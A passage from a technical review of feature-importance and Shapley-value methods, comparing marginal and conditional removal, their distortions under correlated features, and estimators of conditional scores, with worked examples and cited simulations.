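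The PFI of a linear function depends only on each feature's coefficient and variance, so correlation does not change the correct ranking. When $X_1$ and $X_2$ were independent, all three models recovered this ranking. At a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked $X_1$ and $X_2$ above $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$, which have the same coefficient, and often above $X_9$, which has a larger one. The linear regression still ranked the features correctly. The distortion therefore requires both dependent features and a flexible model, which are very common together in practice.

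More data reduced the inflation but did not always eliminate it. In another version, $X_1$ and $X_2$ had coefficients of 0.8, so their correct average rank was 4, counting up from the least important feature. As the sample grew from 100 to 5,000 cases, the inflation disappeared when correlations were weak, but when they were strong it only shrank, and the average rank never fell below 5.

An analyst who repeatedly drops the lowest-ranked feature could therefore keep a cluster of correlated features and discard stronger ones.

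Simulations by Hooker and colleagues show that a flexible model gives a biased estimate of the true function's PFI, even for someone who wants exactly that quantity. This problem is narrower than the usual complaint that PFI ignores correlation. Whether an importance score should ignore correlation depends on its purpose, and they accept that this question has no general answer.

### How forests and networks go wrong

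A smaller simulation shows where the bias comes from. The outcome was $X_1$ plus a little noise, and $X_2$ had no effect on it but had a correlation of 0.9 with $X_1$. The 200 training cases lay along the diagonal of a square, but shuffling $X_2$ spread them over the whole square.

The correct prediction is high in the corner where $X_1$ is high and $X_2$ is low, but no training cases fall there. Each tree in a forest predicts the average outcome of the training cases in one rectangular region, so a region that covers this corner averages cases from outside it. If the tree split on $X_1$, those cases come from the high end of the diagonal. If it split on $X_2$, which predicted the outcome almost as well during training, they come from the low end. The forest averages these trees, so its prediction in the corner depends on $X_2$ even though the outcome does not.

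The same thing happens in a simple example. Let $X_1$ be 0 or 1 equally often, and let $X_2$ and the outcome both equal $X_1$. A tree that splits on $X_1$ and a tree that splits on $X_2$ both predict perfectly on the data, and so does their average, $f(x) = (x_1 + x_2)/2$. Shuffling $X_2$ changes its value in half the cases and moves those predictions by 0.5. With squared loss, the PFI of $X_2$ is therefore $0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.125$, compared with 0 for the function $f(x) = x_1$. The PFI of $X_1$ is also 0.125, compared with 0.5 for that function, so extrapolation can lower a score as well as raise one.

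In the ten-feature simulation, both correlated features gained importance. Hooker and colleagues attribute this partly to the strong signal the two features share, which leads the trees to split on them more often.

Neural networks go wrong in a different way. Across 100 networks trained on data from the same small simulation, predictions varied much more from one network to another away from the data than near it. Shuffling a feature moves many cases into this unstable area, where the swings in the predictions make the feature look important.

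### A useless model with a high score

Ewald and colleagues give an extreme case that needs no simulation. Let $X_1$ follow a standard normal distribution, let $X_2$ be an exact copy of it, and let $Y$ be a standard normal outcome unrelated to either. The model is $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$. On every real case it predicts zero, so its average squared error is $\mathrm{Var}(Y) = 1$. Write $\tilde{X}_1$ for the shuffled version of $X_1$. The error after shuffling is

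$$\mathrm{Var}(Y - \tilde{X}_1 + X_2) = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3$$

so the PFI of $X_1$ is 2, although $X_1$ has nothing to do with the outcome and has no effect on any real prediction. A model that always predicts zero would behave identically on all real data and have a PFI of 0.

These two models have the same loss on the data, so the loss gives no reason to prefer either one. For any number $c$, the model $c(x_1 - x_2)$ also has this loss, and its PFI is $2c^2$, so the score could be any positive number.

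Marginal SHAP has the same problem. When $x_1 = x_2 = 2$, the prediction equals the average prediction, but marginal SHAP gives $X_1$ a contribution of 2 and $X_2$ a contribution of −2. CFI is zero for both features because each is an exact copy of the other, so the redrawn value always equals the original. Marginal SAGE is also zero for both features, but only because two errors cancel. Adding either feature first raises the loss by 1, and then adding the other lowers it by 1.

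Exact copies are rare in real data, though near-copies and columns that add up to a total are common.

### Removal that creates outliers

In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested marginal SHAP on a task with a known right answer. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In the 99% of cases that were ordinary, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, which flags cases that are easy to separate from the rest, identified every outlier correctly.

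The first five features make a case an outlier, so they should get the five largest scores. With marginal removal, about a quarter of the explanations failed this test with hardly any noise, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. Conditional removal produced far fewer errors.

The errors arise because the calculation replaces removed features with values from a randomly chosen case. Suppose an outlier's hidden value is 1. The calculation keeps some of the features that equal 1 and takes the rest from the random case, whose hidden value is 0 about half the time. When it is 0, the result is a mixture of zeros and ones, which is what an outlier looks like. Frye and colleagues confirmed that the model's outputs on these spliced cases had a very different distribution from its outputs on real ones.

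The test favours conditional removal in two ways. First, the researchers knew the exact distributions, which analysts of real data do not. Second, the model's job was to detect broken correlations, which marginal removal creates. Still, fraud detection and equipment monitoring often look for broken correlations too, so the result is a serious concern for anyone who explains alerts with marginal SHAP.

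### Negative scores for helpful features

Frye and colleagues also found features that improved a model but received negative global scores. They averaged the SHAP values for the probability of each case's true class, so the scores added up to a gain in accuracy. In their synthetic example, the two features can represent disease severity and treatment intensity, and the outcome can represent death. Sicker patients get more treatment, so treatment is associated with a higher risk of death overall, but at any given severity it slightly lowers the risk. In a decision tree that matched this pattern precisely, treatment got a positive score under conditional removal and a negative one under marginal removal.

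A linear version with squared loss shows why. Let severity $X_1$ and treatment $X_2$ be normal with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Let the risk be $X_1 - 0.3X_2$, and let the model predict it exactly.

| Score | Severity | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SAGE | 0.76 | −0.15 |
| Conditional SAGE | 0.47 | 0.14 |

When only the treatment is available, marginal removal averages over patients of every severity, so the restricted model predicts $-0.3x_2$, a low risk for heavily treated patients. But those patients are sicker than average and have a higher risk, so the prediction moves in the wrong direction and raises the loss by 0.39. Adding treatment after severity lowers the loss by 0.09, so treatment's average contribution to reducing the loss is −0.15.

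The distortion here comes from giving too much weight to combinations of severity and treatment that rarely occur, not from strange model behaviour, since the formula is correct everywhere. It also makes a negative marginal SAGE value less useful as a warning, because even a perfect model can have one, whereas a clearly negative conditional value shows that the model could be better.

The same thing happened with real data. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to classify abalone, a type of shellfish, as younger or older than the median age. The features included four weights and three lengths, all closely correlated. One feature's marginal score was large and negative, so it could not be that feature's share of the model's accuracy.

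### Models that agree on the data

All these examples have the same cause. When features depend closely on one another, many functions give the same predictions on all realistic cases and differ only on unrealistic ones. Conditional scores are the same for all these functions because they use only predictions on realistic cases, but marginal scores can differ because they also use predictions on unrealistic cases.

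Frye and colleagues compared two models that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than \$50,000. The models agreed in 98.5% of cases. Their conditional scores for sex were similar, but their marginal scores differed, and one was zero. The models were not identical, but an auditor who read only the marginal scores would expect a much larger difference in how they treated men and women.

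Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, turn this observation into a theory of stability. Take two models $f$ and $g$, and let $\|\cdot\|$ be the root-mean-square size of a difference over real cases. For conditional SHAP values, taken together over all features, they prove that

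$$\|\phi(f) - \phi(g)\| \le \|f - g\|$$

If two models make nearly the same predictions on real cases, their conditional explanations are also nearly the same. For marginal SHAP, a similar bound has been proved only when the distance between the models also counts their differences on spliced cases, which combine feature values from different real cases.

One of their examples has three features with mean zero. The first two are noisy readings of the same quantity, which has variance 1, and the third is independent. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The models $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ and $2x_1 + x_3$ then typically differ by only about 0.14 on real cases. For a case with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 0$, both predict 2:

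| Model | Marginal $X_1$ | Marginal $X_2$ | Conditional $X_1$ | Conditional $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $2x_1 + x_3$ | 2 | 0 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

Lenders retrain their models regularly. If retraining moved the model from the first row to the second, almost every applicant would get the same decision as before, but the lender would give some of them different reasons for it.

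The instability can be unbounded. Suppose two features measure the same quantity, each with noise of standard deviation $\delta$, and the model is $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{\delta}$. As $\delta$ shrinks, the predictions approach zero while the marginal SHAP values grow without limit. At $\delta = 0.01$, a typical prediction has magnitude of about 0.14, but marginal SHAP splits it into two contributions of magnitude around 10 that nearly cancel.

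The theorem shows what is possible, but not how often it happens. Many training methods penalise large coefficients, which would rule out the last model. They also tend to share weight between near-copies, which would favour the first row of the table over the second. But the census result suggests that the problem can still arise in models people might use in practice.

### When unusual inputs matter

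Defenders of marginal removal have a causal argument for it, but they also answer the charge of extrapolation directly. They argue that a model is a function over all possible inputs, so its behaviour on unusual ones is a real part of that function. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* describes marginal scores as "true to the model" because they depend only on how the model turns inputs into outputs. On this view, $x_1 - x_2$ and a constant zero are different models, so it is correct for their scores to differ.

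Hooker and colleagues partly agree. They distinguish a "model audit", which describes how a fixed, fitted model behaves, from an attempt to learn about the true relationship behind the data. Their claim of bias applies to the second use. An auditor can calculate the PFI of a particular forest, and the result correctly describes that forest.

This reply is strongest when the model may actually receive unusual inputs. A typing error can turn 3 years of experience into 35. If one of the two thermometers in the ice-cream example broke, they would give different readings, and it would matter a great deal which one the model used. When a lender expands into another country, old correlations may no longer hold.

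However, a marginal score is a poor way to look for such dangers. It weights each spliced case by how often its parts occur separately, which has little to do with how likely the whole case is to occur. It also combines behaviour on ordinary and impossible cases, so the reader cannot tell which produced a high score. Frye and colleagues similarly object that evaluating a model on spliced data is not a controlled study of how it depends on its inputs. If the concern is broken sensors, testing the model on readings from a broken sensor would be more informative.

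### Retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues recommend methods that never evaluate a model far from its training data. Analysts can resample the feature conditional on the others, as CFI does, or drop the feature and retrain, as LOCO does. They can also retrain the model on data with the feature shuffled ("permute-and-relearn") or conditionally resampled ("condition-and-relearn").

In the ten-feature simulation, all four methods ranked the features in the same order for every type of model. For squared loss and an optimal model, they also have the same theoretical target, except that CFI's is twice as large because the redrawn values add noise to the loss. All four give $X_1$ and $X_2$ lower scores as the correlation rises. They replace PFI more than they correct it, since they measure what a feature adds beyond the other features.

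Permute-and-relearn can also produce too many false positives in statistical tests. Hooker and colleagues added noise features that were correlated with the original ten but gave no further information about the outcome. A test at the 5% level should declare such features important about 5% of the time. With permute-and-relearn, the rate was often well above that, especially when there were many noise features, because shuffling the noise features also destroys their correlation with the original ones. With condition-and-relearn, which redraws features conditionally, the rate stayed close to 5%, which is why they regard it as essentially the gold standard.

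In a comparison of rankings on hourly bike rentals, temperature was important for forests under the standard permutation score but quite unimportant under permute-and-relearn. The dataset also records the "feels-like" temperature, which a retrained model could use instead, so the low score doesn't show that the original forest ignored temperature. Retraining is therefore the wrong method for an audit, because the score describes the retrained model rather than the one in use.

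### Restricting the shuffle

Some newer methods keep the original model and restrict the replacement values. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose two such methods in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. The main one first uses the ranks of each feature's values to convert them to a normal distribution. It then predicts the feature being assessed from all the others, shuffles the prediction errors among the cases, adds them to the predictions and converts the results to the original scale. A replacement can never fall outside the feature's observed range. If a Gaussian copula describes how the features depend on one another, the new cases have the same distribution as the real ones. The other method replaces the shuffling step with knockoffs, artificial variables that imitate how the originals relate to one another.

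Borgonovo and colleagues reran the ten-feature simulation. At a correlation of 0.9, the true score of $X_1$ and $X_2$ under restricted shuffling is about 0.03, compared with 0.17 when they are independent. Both methods gave estimates close to the true score for linear regressions and neural networks, but their estimates varied more for forests.

The method succeeded in a simulation that uses a Gaussian copula, which is exactly the condition that the method assumes. The paper also treats the conditional score as the truth and any difference from it as an error. Ordinary PFI gave the linear regression a score of about 0.17 for $X_1$ at both correlations. This score measures marginal rather than conditional importance, and it is the correct PFI of a linear function, with no extrapolation error.

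The paper's results for Boston house prices are better evidence of real distortion. The data have 506 records and 13 features, and the model was a linear regression that included products of pairs of features. Shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the average squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices is about 84, so predicting the mean price for every record would have given a much smaller error. ZN's score fell to 0.72 under the restricted shuffle.

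SHAP values for the same regression were just as strange. For one record with a price of 8.8 (in thousands of dollars) and a prediction of 6.0, the property-tax rate received a SHAP value of 448. One of the predictions used to compute it was −1,000, or minus one million dollars. The forest was much less affected because its predictions are averages of training outcomes and cannot leave their range, whereas a product of two features can become enormous when the features take values that never occur together.

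However, the two restricted methods disagreed. The knockoff version gave ZN a score of 54, about 75 times as high as the other method's. The two methods should give the same result if the Gaussian copula is right, so at least one of them works badly on these data. ZN is zero for most records, which makes it poorly suited to a method that converts ranks to a normal scale.

Borgonovo and colleagues also plot the distribution of the model's predictions before and after shuffling. If the distribution gains long tails after shuffling, the model is extrapolating badly, so the plot is useful whichever score an analyst prefers.

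### Small steps and groups

Accumulated local effects (ALE), a plotting technique Apley and Zhu introduced in 2020, avoids cases far from the data by moving each feature only a short way. It divides a feature's range into intervals. For the cases in each interval, it moves the feature to the lower and upper edges, holds the other features fixed, and averages the change in the prediction. Adding up these averages across intervals gives a curve of the feature's effect.

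Borgonovo and colleagues derived two importance scores from ALE, with mixed results. The first averages the squared changes. In the ten-feature simulation, its values and ranking were both far from the truth, which the researchers attributed to extrapolation. Part of the error in the values must come from the score's definition, because narrower intervals make every change smaller. For a linear model, doubling the number of intervals divides the score by four. The second score averages squared slopes, so it doesn't shrink as the intervals narrow. Even at a correlation of 0.9, it rated the correlated pair no higher or lower than features $X_3$ to $X_5$.

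All five features have the same coefficient, so the slope-based score is right to rate them equally for an auditor who wants to know how strongly the model responds to each input. Borgonovo and colleagues consider the equal scores a flaw because the conditional scores of $X_1$ and $X_2$ are lower. Slope-based scores look promising for audits, but there is little evidence so far, and their values still depend on the choice of intervals.

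Analysts can also shuffle dependent features together, so that each replacement pair comes from one real case. In the $x_1 - x_2$ example, shuffling the two copies as a pair leaves every prediction at zero, so the pair has a PFI of 0. Scoring features separately is not a substitute for scoring them jointly. For example, if a correct model is $x_1 + x_2$, and the features are normal with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, each feature has a PFI of 2 and a CFI of 0.38, but the pair has a PFI of 7.6. Hooker and colleagues say the most reliable way they know to detect importance masked by correlation between features is to remove or shuffle features in pairs and then retrain the model.

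The same idea works for Shapley values if each group of features counts as one player. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that when the groups are independent of one another, marginal and conditional group scores are the same, so the marginal scores become stable too. Grouping also takes much less computation, because 20 features in 5 groups have only 32 subsets of groups instead of over a million subsets of features. If ordinary SHAP values are instead added up within each group, the marginal and conditional sums generally agree only if the model also has no interactions between groups.

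In real data, groups of features are seldom fully independent of each other, so the analyst has to decide where to draw the boundaries. Miroshnikov and colleagues draw them using a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relations. Grouping works well when the features in a group measure nearly the same thing, such as the weights and lengths of abalone. It is less useful to an auditor who needs a score for sex alone but gets one for a group that also contains occupation and marital status.

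## How conditional removal distorts explanations

Conditional removal avoids the impossible cases described in the last section, but its scores depend on how the features are related as well as on the model. It can therefore give credit to a feature the model ignores and too little to one the model relies on. The analyst also has to estimate these relations from data, and a poor estimate can be worse than ignoring the relations.

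### Credit for features the model never uses

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a binary version of the earlier example with an exact copy. Both features are 0 or 1 equally often and always equal each other, the model is $f(x) = x_1$, and its average prediction is 1/2. With conditional removal, adding $X_2$ first moves the average output from 1/2 to $x_1$, and adding it after $X_1$ changes nothing:

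$$\phi_2 = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(x_1 - \frac{1}{2}\right) + (x_1 - x_1)\right] = \frac{x_1}{2} - \frac{1}{4}$$

The unused feature scores 0.25 when both features are 1 and −0.25 when both are 0, exactly the same as $X_1$.

This is consistent with the dummy axiom because $X_2$ changes the value function here, even though it never changes the model's output.

Conditional removal can give a feature that the model uses a score with the wrong sign. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider the model $100x_1 + x_2$ with three equally common cases: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 always raises the prediction by 1. But $x_2$ is 0 only when $x_1$ is 1, so conditioning on $x_2 = 0$ also fixes the much larger term, $100x_1$, at 100. The conditional score of $X_2$ is about 16.1 in the case (1, 0) and −7.9 in the case (1, 1), while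 the marginal scores are −0.67 and 0.33.

Chen and colleagues found that conditional SHAP can credit a feature the model doesn't use. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. The data covered 25,535 people from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a large American study. They explained the model with conditional SHAP twice, first with those four features and then with body mass index (BMI) as a fifth. BMI was not an input to the model, but it got credit because it is correlated with features that were. The other features became relatively less important.

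The other scores have to change because the total is fixed. In the binary example, $X_1$ gets the whole $x_1 - 1/2$ if the explanation covers only $X_1$. Adding $X_2$ halves this score, and adding eight more copies reduces it to a tenth of the original, although the model and its predictions don't change. Two analysts can therefore get different conditional scores for the same model just because one of them kept more unused columns in the dataset.

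Unused features are common because some training methods drop features automatically. Lasso regression, for example, sets many coefficients to zero. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a lasso regression to data on 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten features, but conditional removal gave non-zero scores to all ten.

Janzing and colleagues also tried to show by experiment that marginal removal is better. They fitted linear models to smartphone sensor data and measured how far each kind of score was from $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. The conditional scores were further away, but this formula is itself the marginal SHAP value of a linear model, so the experiment can show how much the two kinds of score differ but not which is right.

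Chen and colleagues reply that credit for an unused feature can be useful. Suppose a lender removes ethnicity from its model but keeps postcode, which partly reveals it. Marginal removal gives ethnicity a score of zero, while conditional removal can show that the predictions still depend on it indirectly. Whether such credit is a fault depends on what the explanation is for.

Conditional SHAP is, however, a rather roundabout test for hidden proxies. In the binary example, the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ have identical conditional scores, so an auditor could not tell from the scores whether the lender had removed the forbidden feature. Chen and colleagues note that a correlation analysis can also find proxies. An even simpler check is to compare the model's average prediction for each ethnic group. This average is the output of the conditional restricted model when ethnicity is the only known feature.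 The check requires no Shapley values, and unused columns cannot affect it.

### Credit that vanishes between near-copies

With CFI, which redraws one feature to fit all the others, conditioning can make credit disappear. Suppose a correct model is $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + 0.3x_3$, and all three features are normal with variance 1. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are near-copies with a correlation of 0.99, and $X_3$ is independent of both. With squared loss:

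| Feature | PFI | CFI | Conditional SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 2.00 | 0.04 | 1.99 |
| $X_2$ | 2.00 | 0.04 | 1.99 |
| $X_3$ | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ as one group | 7.96 | 7.96 | 3.98 |

The near-copies $X_1$ and $X_2$ together account for 98% of the variance in the predictions, yet CFI ranks each of them below $X_3$. Because $X_2$ almost determines $X_1$, a redrawn $X_1$ typically differs from the original by only 0.2, while a shuffled one differs by 1.4. In the ice-cream example, CFI was zero even though redrawing the station's reading changed the predictions. Here, redrawing barely changes the predictions, so an auditor who measured changes in predictions rather than in loss would also miss the model's reliance on the near-copies, unless they used marginal removal.

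Dropping either near-copy and retraining the model would raise the average loss by only 0.02, but dropping every feature with a CFI below 0.1 would remove both and raise it by 3.98.

The analyst can fix this by redrawing $X_1$ and $X_2$ together, conditional on $X_3$ alone. Neither feature can then preserve the other's information, so the pair gets its full score. The analyst has to group the features before redrawing, because their separate CFI scores add up to only 0.08. Conditional Shapley values split the credit between near-copies instead of losing it, and here the separate scores add up to the group's score. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, propose adding the Shapley values of dependent features.

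Grouping also helps with unused copies. In the binary example, the group of $X_1$ and $X_2$ scores $x_1 - 1/2$, the same as $X_1$ alone, so adding copies to the group does not change its score. However, the score does not show which members of the group the model uses.

### Credit created by conditioning

Two unrelated things can become related once a third is known. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. The reading is

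$$G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + \text{noise}$$

where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate eaten, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. In this made-up population, 15% of patients have diabetes. Carbohydrate intake is normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, and has no connection with diabetes.

Martin and Haufe apply Shapley values to the best possible predictor from each set of features. A glucose reading of 130 on its own implies an 18% chance of diabetes. Knowing about breakfast changes this a great deal:

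| Carbohydrates eaten | Probability of diabetes | Shapley value of glucose | Shapley value of carbohydrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 97% | +42 points | +40 points |
| 90 | 0.2% | −6 points | −9 points |

A big breakfast accounts for the high glucose reading, so there is less reason to suspect diabetes. A careless reader could wrongly conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. Statisticians call carbohydrate intake a suppressor here because it improves the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another feature, glucose. Breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose, and fixing the value of a common effect makes its causes dependent.

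Marginal removal doesn't solve this problem. At any given glucose reading, the predicted risk falls as carbohydrate intake at breakfast rises, so the marginal SHAP values for carbohydrate intake fall too. Using carbohydrate intake this way is correct for prediction, but its SHAP values don't measure how it affects health.

Conditional removal introduces its own distortion when the model ignores the suppressor. Suppose a lender's model uses only the applicant's income. The data also contain the partner's income, which is independent of the applicant's and has the same distribution, and the household income, the sum of the two. The partner's income alone provides no information about the prediction, but anyone who also knows the household income can subtract the partner's income to get the applicant's.

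Household income alone explains half the variance of the prediction, and adding the partner's income explains the other half. The partner's income therefore contributes 1/2 when it is added after household income and before the applicant's income, and nothing otherwise. That happens in one of the six orders, so its Shapley effect is 1/12 of the total variance. The applicant's income gets 7/12 and household income 4/12. Conditional removal thus gives the partner's income credit even though the model does not use it and it is independent of the prediction. Marginal removal assigns all of the variance to the applicant's income.

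Martin and Haufe show that conditioning can also reverse the apparent effect of an informative feature. They predicted diabetes from BMI, blood glucose and average blood sugar in a simulated population where people with a high BMI were more likely to have diabetes. High values of BMI still tended to get negative Shapley values. BMI and diabetes both affect the two blood measurements, so among patients with the same measurements, a high BMI makes diabetes a less likely explanation for the results.

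A similar pattern appeared in real measurements of eight proteins. One protein, PKC, had a slight positive association with the target protein, but its Shapley values were mixed or even negative. In the accepted causal graph, which shows which of these proteins affect which, PKC and the target have several common effects.

Their remedy, cc-Shapley, changes how the calculation treats the features that are already present. Instead of observing their values, it imagines someone setting them:

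$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]$$

These differences replace the usual contributions in the Shapley formula. If a doctor set a patient's glucose level artificially, the level would no longer be evidence of diabetes, and breakfast would have nothing to explain away. Breakfast therefore scores zero. Glucose still gets credit for being more informative when we know what the patient ate.

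The method requires a causal graph, which analysts seldom have, and assumes that the features and the outcome have no hidden common causes. Martin and Haufe used an existing algorithm to recover the graph from data in 3,000 simulated linear systems, but they had generated the data with the non-normal noise the algorithm needs. The calculation also requires two fitted models for every combination of a feature and a set of other features. Even with a perfect graph, the method gives the wrong score for an audit, because breakfast gets zero although the best predictor uses it to improve accuracy.

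### Learning which values go together

Calculating all the exact conditional scores so far requires knowing how the features depend on one another. With real data, the obvious method is to average the model's output over the cases that share the known values. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this fails when values are unique, as they often are for continuous features.

The house has a predicted price of 310 thousand euros, and the average prediction is 200 thousand. If the data recorded its exact coordinates instead of its district, and no other house had the same floor area or coordinates, knowing either feature would leave only this house to average over. The restricted model would then return 310 thousand. Whichever feature came first would get the whole difference of 110 thousand and the other would get nothing, so each would score 55 thousand when averaged over both orders. With unique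 values like these, the features would split the difference equally for any model and any number of features. In the diabetes data, a tiny amount of noise in the measurements would make the values unique and give BMI and sex identical scores, although the model doesn't use sex.

A natural fix is to include cases whose values are close but not identical. Sundararajan and Najmi tried treating values as equal if they were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other. The scores depended on the width, and it was unclear which width was right. A narrow band leaves few cases to average, and a band wide enough to include every case is equivalent to marginal removal.

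Other methods build a model of the dependence. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, compare several families of them. The Gaussian method assumes that the features are jointly normal, and estimates their means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ from the data. The missing features then also follow a normal distribution, with mean

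$$\mu_{-S} + \Sigma_{-S,S}\,\Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}(x_S - \mu_S)$$

The Gaussian method draws replacements for the missing features from a conditional normal distribution and averages the model's outputs over those draws. The mean of this distribution is the ordinary mean of the missing features, adjusted for how far the known features are from their own means. The Gaussian copula method does the same after converting each feature to a normal scale, so it also works for features with skewed distributions.

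Generative methods assume no such formula. One method grows a decision tree for each subset of features. The tree uses the known features to sort the training cases into groups in which the missing features have similar distributions, and the method draws replacements from the group that the case being explained falls into. Another method trains a single neural network to fill in randomly hidden features, so it can produce replacements for any subset.

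Regression methods skip the replacements and estimate the restricted model directly by training a regression to predict the model's output from the known features. The analyst can train a separate regression for each subset of features or a single one for all subsets. Separate regressions are usually more accurate, but a model with 14 features requires 16,382 of them.

### How accurate the estimates are

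Olsen and colleagues first simulated eight jointly normal features, whose conditional Shapley values they could calculate to any precision. When the features were dependent, the Gaussian and copula methods were usually the most accurate, as expected, and marginal removal was often the worst at high correlations. When the features followed a skewed distribution, the Gaussian method did worse and the generative neural network did very well. With only 100 training cases rather than 1,000, marginal removal became relatively more accurate, because there was too little data to learn the dependence well.

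The true scores are unknown for real data, so Olsen and colleagues measured the average squared gap between the model's full output and the estimated restricted model. The true conditional average minimises this gap, so a smaller gap indicates a better estimate, though the minimum is unknown. The table also includes 2026 results for TabPFN, a newer regression method. The columns have different scales, so values can be compared only within a column.

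| Estimator | Abalone age | Diabetes progression | Wine quality | Census income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal removal | 8.68 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Gaussian | 1.35 | 0.127 | 0.118 | not applicable |
| Gaussian copula | 1.22 | 0.127 | 0.107 | not applicable |
| Generative neural network | 1.18 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate linear regressions | 1.68 | 0.126 | 0.146 | 0.043 |
| Separate random forests | 1.24 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
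| Separate boosted trees | 1.19 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
| TabPFN, best separate version | 1.14 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

Marginal removal differs most from the other methods on the abalone data, where the continuous features have an average correlation of 0.89. This large difference isn't an error if the goal is to get marginal scores.

More worryingly, the wrong estimator of the conditional average can take a long time to compute and still end up further from conditional SHAP than marginal removal, which ignores the dependence between features. On the wine and census data, separate linear regressions did slightly worse than marginal removal. One neural network trained on all subsets at once had a gap of 0.085 on the census data, twice that of marginal removal.

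Olsen and colleagues advise using a regression of the same type as the model being explained. For example, the wine model was a random forest, and separate random forests approximated it best. The Gaussian and copula methods work well when their assumptions roughly hold but don't directly handle categories such as occupation. The best estimators can be very slow. On the census data, separate boosted trees took 35 days of processor time and separate random forests took 98.

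Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, try to reduce this computation with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. TabPFN takes a table of training cases along with the new cases and makes predictions without further training, so it is practical to run a separate regression for every subset.

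TabPFN had the smallest gap on three of five datasets (diabetes and two versions of the abalone data). For the abalone version that includes sex, it beat the previous best method by about 3% and took 4 minutes instead of 12 hours, although it ran on a graphics card and the older method ran on an ordinary processor. The improvement on the diabetes data was negligible.

Olsen and Christensen's description of TabPFN as "only marginally worse" where it does not win is fair for the census data but not for the wine data. On the wine data, its best version had a gap of 0.129, compared with 0.071 for separate random forests, and four of its six versions had gaps between 0.142 and 0.145, about the same as marginal removal. The wine model's predictions change in steps, which TabPFN seems to reproduce poorly. TabPFN also did badly when the researchers gave it the full dataset and marked the removed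 features as missing in the cases to be explained. They suspect that its training included few tables with entire columns missing.

### Confidence intervals for conditional scores

These estimators produce scores without margins of error. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, derives confidence intervals for a score called "conditional SAGE". Despite its name, this score is a Shapley effect, since it is based on the squared gap between the restricted and full outputs rather than on the true outcomes.

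The method fits a Gaussian copula on part of the data and calculates the scores on the rest, then repeats this so that each part is scored in turn. Squaring an estimated gap would overstate the squared gap on average, because random error in the estimate adds to the square. Gnasso therefore splits the random replacements into two halves, estimates the gap from each half and multiplies the two estimates. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average.

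With 500 cases and independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true score in 91% to 96% of simulations. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, this coverage fell to 73% for one and 68% for the other. These percentages come from only 60 simulations, so they are uncertain by several points, but the shortfall is clear. Using more data did not correct the shortfall. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends scoring the features as a group or estimating the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. Coverage also fell, to 80% and 88%, when two features depended on each other more strongly at low values, a pattern that a Gaussian copula cannot represent.

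Even a reliable interval is little evidence of which features the model uses. In another simulation, the model was $2x_1 + x_3$, and the unused feature $X_2$ had a correlation of 0.8 with $X_1$. The true conditional score of $X_2$ was 1.28, and its estimate was significantly above zero in all 60 runs. Gnasso calls the results a valid statement of "model-internal feature use", which this simulation contradicts. A conditional score of this kind is zero only if the feature adds nothing to any subset of the others, which is rare when features are dependent. In Gnasso's two applications, to concrete strength and California house prices, all eight features in each dataset were significant.

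## Should an explanation follow the model or the data?

Marginal scores can depend on predictions for people who don't exist, and conditional scores can give credit to a feature the model never reads. These objections don't settle which kind of removal is right, because defenders of each can reply that the supposed fault is what a score should measure. Several researchers have therefore argued from principle.

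### The causal argument for marginal removal

Janzing and colleagues base their case on the difference between observing a value and setting it. A low barometer reading makes a storm more likely, but pushing the needle down does not. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation concerns the algorithm's inputs as causes of its output.
2. Dropping some inputs means intervening on the others, which the analyst sets to the values in the case at hand.
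3. This intervention leaves the distribution of the dropped inputs unchanged.
4. The analyst should therefore average over the ordinary distribution of the dropped inputs, which is marginal removal.

In the notation of causal inference, the conclusion is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{-S})\right]$$

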